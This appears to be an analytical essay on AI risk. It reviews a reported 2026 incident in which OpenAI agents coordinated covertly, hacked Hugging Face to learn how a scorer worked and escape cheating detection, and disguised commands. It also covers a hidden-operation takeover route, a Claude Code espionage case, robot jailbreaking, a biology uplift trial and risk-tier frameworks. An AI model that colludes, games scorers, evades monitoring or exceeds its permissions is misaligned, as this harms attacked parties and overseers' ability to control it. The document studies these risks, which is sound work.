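In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without being told to. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, learned about the incident during a total of six days at OpenAI.

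*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) gives Cotra's personal view of the findings that about 1,200 agents OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Most of those attacked Hugging Face to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could keep it from detecting their cheating. Cotra had assumed they wanted the answers to their test, which they had already found a way to get.

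Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent disguised a command it was running, although these seemed to be small and fairly obvious trials. The investigation covered only 7 to 13 July, so its figures describe only part of what happened. Redwood Research notes that, by OpenAI's account, agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that the compromise of OpenAI's systems continued after 13 July.

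The agents had no bodies, but were skilled at hacking and could pursue a shared plan for days. Their autonomy in practice was far greater than OpenAI had permitted, so anyone who judged the risk from their permissions would have underestimated it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers warn better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. A reader of Cotra's post asks why OpenAI hadn't run the tests on computers with no internet connection. That would have removed the agents' access to Hugging Face, but companies can't do the same for agents whose jobs require the internet.

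The incident makes it more plausible that software alone could cause a physical catastrophe, because agents that can break into one company's servers may also be able to break into those of a company that runs dangerous machinery. How likely they are to succeed depends on how well that company protects its controls. The incident does not prove that such a catastrophe can happen, because the known harm was to computer systems.

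### Could a takeover last without robots?

Defenders of the reassuring argument can limit it to lasting takeovers. Coefficient Giving, following Cotra's earlier work, argues that an AI system that attacks the people who maintain its hardware undermines its own survival. A lasting takeover would then require self-sufficient AI, which could maintain itself and grow without human labour, and that would require much better robots.

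*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* points out that an AI without robots could kill everyone, but would destroy itself too. Such an AI could also dominate people. It would need independent robots only to rule a world with no humans in it.

The reply has a serious gap because an AI system without robots could still dominate people. No human dictator can grow all his own food or repair his own power stations, yet some have ruled for decades because enough people kept working. An AI system in power would also depend on people, who could disrupt its supply of chips. But this dependence would not by itself remove it from power, and it could meanwhile have people build the robots it lacked.

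In her post on the Hugging Face attack, Cotra describes a route of this kind. Agents would first set up a hidden operation inside an AI company. They would then recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring, and eventually control how the company develops later systems. If governments and militaries fully depended on those systems by then, the agents might be able to seize what she calls "hard power". All the steps before that seizure could happen inside computers.

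Cotra wrote in August 2026 that leading agents could probably set up such a hidden operation within six months. One reader clarifies that this estimate is for the first step, not for a takeover. Cotra also felt that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full takeover. No scale exists for checking "halfway", and she acknowledges that the agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky or to plan for the long term.

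Sienicki and Sienicki warn that evidence for one step towards catastrophe does not automatically support the whole path. There is now good evidence that agents can cooperate without permission and break into other companies. There is much weaker evidence that they could hide for months inside a company that is looking for them, and nobody has seen agents take control of a government. Slow progress in robotics makes a takeover in which AI does without people less likely, but it offers little protection against one in which people keep working.

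### "Capability is rising fast, so the risk is too"

AI capability has risen quickly on every broad measure, but it does not follow that risk is rising equally fast. Capability has no unit, so "equally fast" has no clear meaning. A ten-point gain on Epoch AI's index, for example, does not make a model any particular percentage more dangerous.

Risk also depends on how well people can control what AI does. Sienicki and Sienicki express this as a gap:

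G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI(t) is the consequential things AI systems can do at time t, and C_control(t) is the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor, limit and stop those systems. The gap widens if AI capabilities grow faster than control. A widening gap doesn't prove that control has failed, because the safeguards may have had a margin to spare. Equally, a constant gap may already be unsafe. Neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the formula cannot produce a risk estimate, but it is a useful reminder that benchmark scores cover only one of the two terms.

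Sienicki and Sienicki treat access and persistence as separate conditions for danger from AI acting by itself. Access is what the system can reach. Even a very capable system may do little harm if it loses that access or if people can easily switch it off. Owners can also withhold permission, and someone following a model's advice may lack the manual skill to carry it out. Any of these obstacles can keep a risk low for years while capability rises.

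If an attack fails only because a model cannot complete one step, a small improvement at that step could greatly increase the risk. Risk may therefore rise more slowly than capability for a while and then much faster.

An agent that is good at hacking needs little else to cause harm through cyberattacks. Hacking means gaining access without permission, so withholding permission does little to stop such an agent. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) describes an earlier case in which a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated Claude Code into spying on about 30 targets. The agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work itself. People directed that operation, whereas OpenAI's agents chose their own target, and neither attack required physical dexterity.

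### Novices in a biology laboratory

Making a biological weapon requires manual skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI helps beginners with this kind of laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

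The five tasks modelled the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus not known to cause disease. Participants received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work without human help. The companies' models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

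The main test was whether participants completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial cannot rule out a large effect in either direction. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about three-quarters to a 2.6-fold increase.

Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. More of the AI group got through 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues monitored. They also combined all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible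 range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Models at the time already outperformed experts on some biology benchmarks, so the trial is good evidence that benchmark scores can rise well ahead of what novices achieve. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show how to hold and move the equipment.

Besides lacking manual skill, participants struggled to get accurate answers from the models, which frequently suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials. Better models could correct these mistakes even if users' manual skill did not improve. Models have improved considerably since the trial, so a new trial might find a larger effect. The result also cannot be applied directly to trained biologists, who already have the manual skills these participants lacked.

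### Where autonomy, generality and intelligence meet

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the most acute risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. By intelligence he means competence at cognitive tasks, which is close to capability. He expands AGI as "Autonomous-General-Intelligence" and says that only humans currently combine all three properties at a high level. In his view, AI with this combination could replace people entirely, and people could not reliably control a system that had all three at a superhuman level.

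By his definition, a system has strong autonomy if it can carry out complex or many-step actions in the real world without significant human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. It has strong generality if it works on a wide range of tasks, including ones it wasn't trained for, and can learn new ones. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, or across a broad range of tasks if it is a general system. He would regulate systems according to how many of these properties they have.

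| Risk tier | System | Requirements before training | Requirements before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | None | None |
| 1 | Strong in one | None | Depend on risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved case that the risk of major harm is low enough, plus independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | An approved safety and security plan | A guaranteed limit on the risk of major harm, a permanent kill switch and other controls |
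| 4 | Also exceeds a limit on computing power | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The prohibition on tier 4 would last until countries agreed to raise the limit. Aguirre would also make developers of systems with all three properties liable for any harm, even if nobody could show they had been careless. Developers could avoid this liability by proving that a system was weak, narrow or passive. He hopes this would push companies towards useful tools that people can control.

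The attack on Hugging Face supports his claim. The agents that carried it out were general language models with expert hacking skills, and they acted for days without human direction. Less autonomous agents would have waited for instructions, and less skilled ones would probably have failed.

The main objection is that people can misuse systems with little autonomy to cause severe harm, as Sienicki and Sienicki note. A narrow, passive model with expert knowledge of viruses would be strong in only one property, so it would fall into tier 1 even if it could help someone start a pandemic. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that such a model should probably go into a higher tier.

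This exception is sensible, but it weakens the rule, because the tier now depends on the subject as well as the three properties. His own examples have the same problem. He describes MuZero, a program that learns to play games, as strong in both generality and intelligence, which puts it in tier 2, above the virology system.

Aguirre can reply that laws and institutions can deal with the misuse of a passive tool, whereas people might never regain control of a superhuman autonomous system. People who see loss of control as by far the worst danger can therefore accept his rule with a few exceptions, but anyone who thinks one engineered pandemic could be just as bad will want capability in dangerous subjects to count by itself.

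Aguirre's scheme doesn't treat embodiment as a separate dimension. He gives robots and self-driving cars as examples of strong autonomy, but lists embodied intelligence among the abilities that contribute to generality. A better robot body might therefore leave a system's tier unchanged.

### Scoring the dimensions separately

Two schemes from 2026 rate risk by the highest score on any dimension instead of counting how many scores are high. One is TrustX, a framework by Liu and colleagues for organisations that build their own agents. It scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions and classes it as high-risk if any score is 3. The dimensions include autonomy, the systems the agent can reach, the possible scale of harm, and whether people can undo its actions.

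This rule keeps an average from hiding one serious danger. An agent with eleven scores of 1 and one score of 3 would average only 1.17, below the 1.5 that TrustX associates with medium risk. Under the published rules, the average never changes the result, because an average of 1.5 requires at least one score of 2 or more, which already makes the agent medium-risk.

None of the framework's twelve scored dimensions measures capability or embodiment, although physical agents, such as robots and self-driving cars, are one of its seven agent types. The scoring distinguishes an agent that can delete a file from one that can break someone's arm only indirectly, through the scores for scale and reversibility.

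*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes rules for who may use which AI systems. Toh and Jain rate a system's capability, its autonomy on a scale from 0 to 4, the consequences of failure in its field, and its purpose and safety record. The highest rating determines whether the system goes in the learning, exploration or frontier tier. Anyone could use systems in the learning tier, but only approved organisations could use those in the frontier tier. Toh and Jain treat autonomy as a multiplier because each misuse or malfunction does more damage when nobody is there to stop it.

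The three schemes' published rules give quite different results for the same systems. The ratings below are illustrations and do not come from the schemes' creators.

| System | Aguirre's tiers | TrustX | MAIAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive expert on viruses | Tier 1, or higher by exception | Depends on the scores for scale of harm and data | Frontier tier, because of the field |
| Robot vacuum | Tier 1 | High risk, because nobody supervises it | Out of scope unless it uses a language model |
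| Unsupervised coding agent with internet access | Probably tier 3 | High risk | Frontier tier |

All three schemes would treat the coding agent as dangerous. TrustX would put a robot vacuum in the same category, which suggests that rating a system by its highest score can raise many false alarms. MAIAM deals best with the virus expert because it assesses the field separately. But the MAIAM paper does not test whether its ratings predict harm, and Liu and colleagues demonstrate their scheme with an illustrative example, so there is little evidence that either scheme would sort real systems correctly.

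### Risks that come with a body

Physical embodiment adds to the risk of serious injury, which nobody can reverse the way a company can often restore a deleted file. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) divides the risks of AI-controlled robots and vehicles into physical, informational, economic and social ones, and acknowledges that many of them extend problems that other AI systems already cause.

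The physical risks include deliberate misuse. Researchers have found that some commercial robots controlled by language models can, like the models themselves, be jailbroken, or made to ignore their safety rules. Jailbreaking a robot could cause a collision with a person, rather than just the forbidden text a chatbot would produce. Robots can also cause accidents because they misunderstand a situation, even if they move well, such as by placing a full glass of milk on a tilted table.

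Greater skill should reduce accidents per hour, but it will also lead people to buy more robots. If the number of working robots triples in a year, the accident rate per robot has to fall by two-thirds to keep the total number of accidents the same. Robots will also have more opportunities to hurt people as they move from fenced factory areas into homes.

A robot's sensors create risks even if it never touches anyone. A fixed security camera covers one room, while a household robot can carry cameras and microphones into every room. Robots that can do physical jobs could also displace workers whom chatbots cannot replace. Perlo and colleagues add that people may become attached to humanlike robots and be distressed when a company changes them or resets their memory.

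Existing law covers the physical risks best. Perlo and colleagues reviewed rules in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires safety testing and prohibits machines from acting beyond their "defined task and movement space". That limit suits a factory arm but is hard to apply to a household robot, whose main appeal is that it can do many tasks in any room. Driverless cars are easier to regulate because they usually stay on roads.

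The degree of autonomy can also determine who pays for an accident. In Germany, the person in the driving seat of a Level 3 car still counts as the driver and may have to take over when prompted. At Level 4, the vehicle's "keeper" is strictly liable for injuries. A household robot might involve a manufacturer, a company that updates the software, a remote operator and an owner. Perlo and colleagues think that holding only the keeper liable would overlook these relationships.

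The review finds major gaps in certifying robots that can move freely among people, testing their safety with reliable benchmarks, and monitoring them after sale. It also criticises EU rules that require companies to keep some safety records for a year under one law and at least six months under another. A company could meet both by keeping the records for a year, so this seems a smaller problem than the lack of reliable safety tests. The review dates from 2025 and mostly leaves out military robots, which may pose some of the greatest physical dangers.

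### Do developers' safety thresholds cover robots?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have frameworks that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches certain dangerous capabilities. Toh and Jain write that tests for these capabilities usually cover biology, chemistry, hacking, persuasion, and a system's ability to spread or copy itself; their list doesn't include physical skill. A robot running one of these companies' models could still come under a framework indirectly, if the model crossed a threshold for a non-physical capability.

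Omitting a threshold for physical skill makes some sense for catastrophic risk, because hacking and help with biological weapons require no robot. It would make less sense if robots began to run laboratories or repair the equipment that AI depends on, since either would remove a need for human cooperation. Such a threshold could specify, for example, that a robot can complete unfamiliar laboratory procedures without human help. Setting one would be difficult now because, as Perlo and colleagues found, there are few reliable safety benchmarks for robots.

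These frameworks also do little about ordinary accidents. A household robot with no biology or hacking capabilities could still injure someone, so product-safety law and independent testing are better suited to preventing such injuries.
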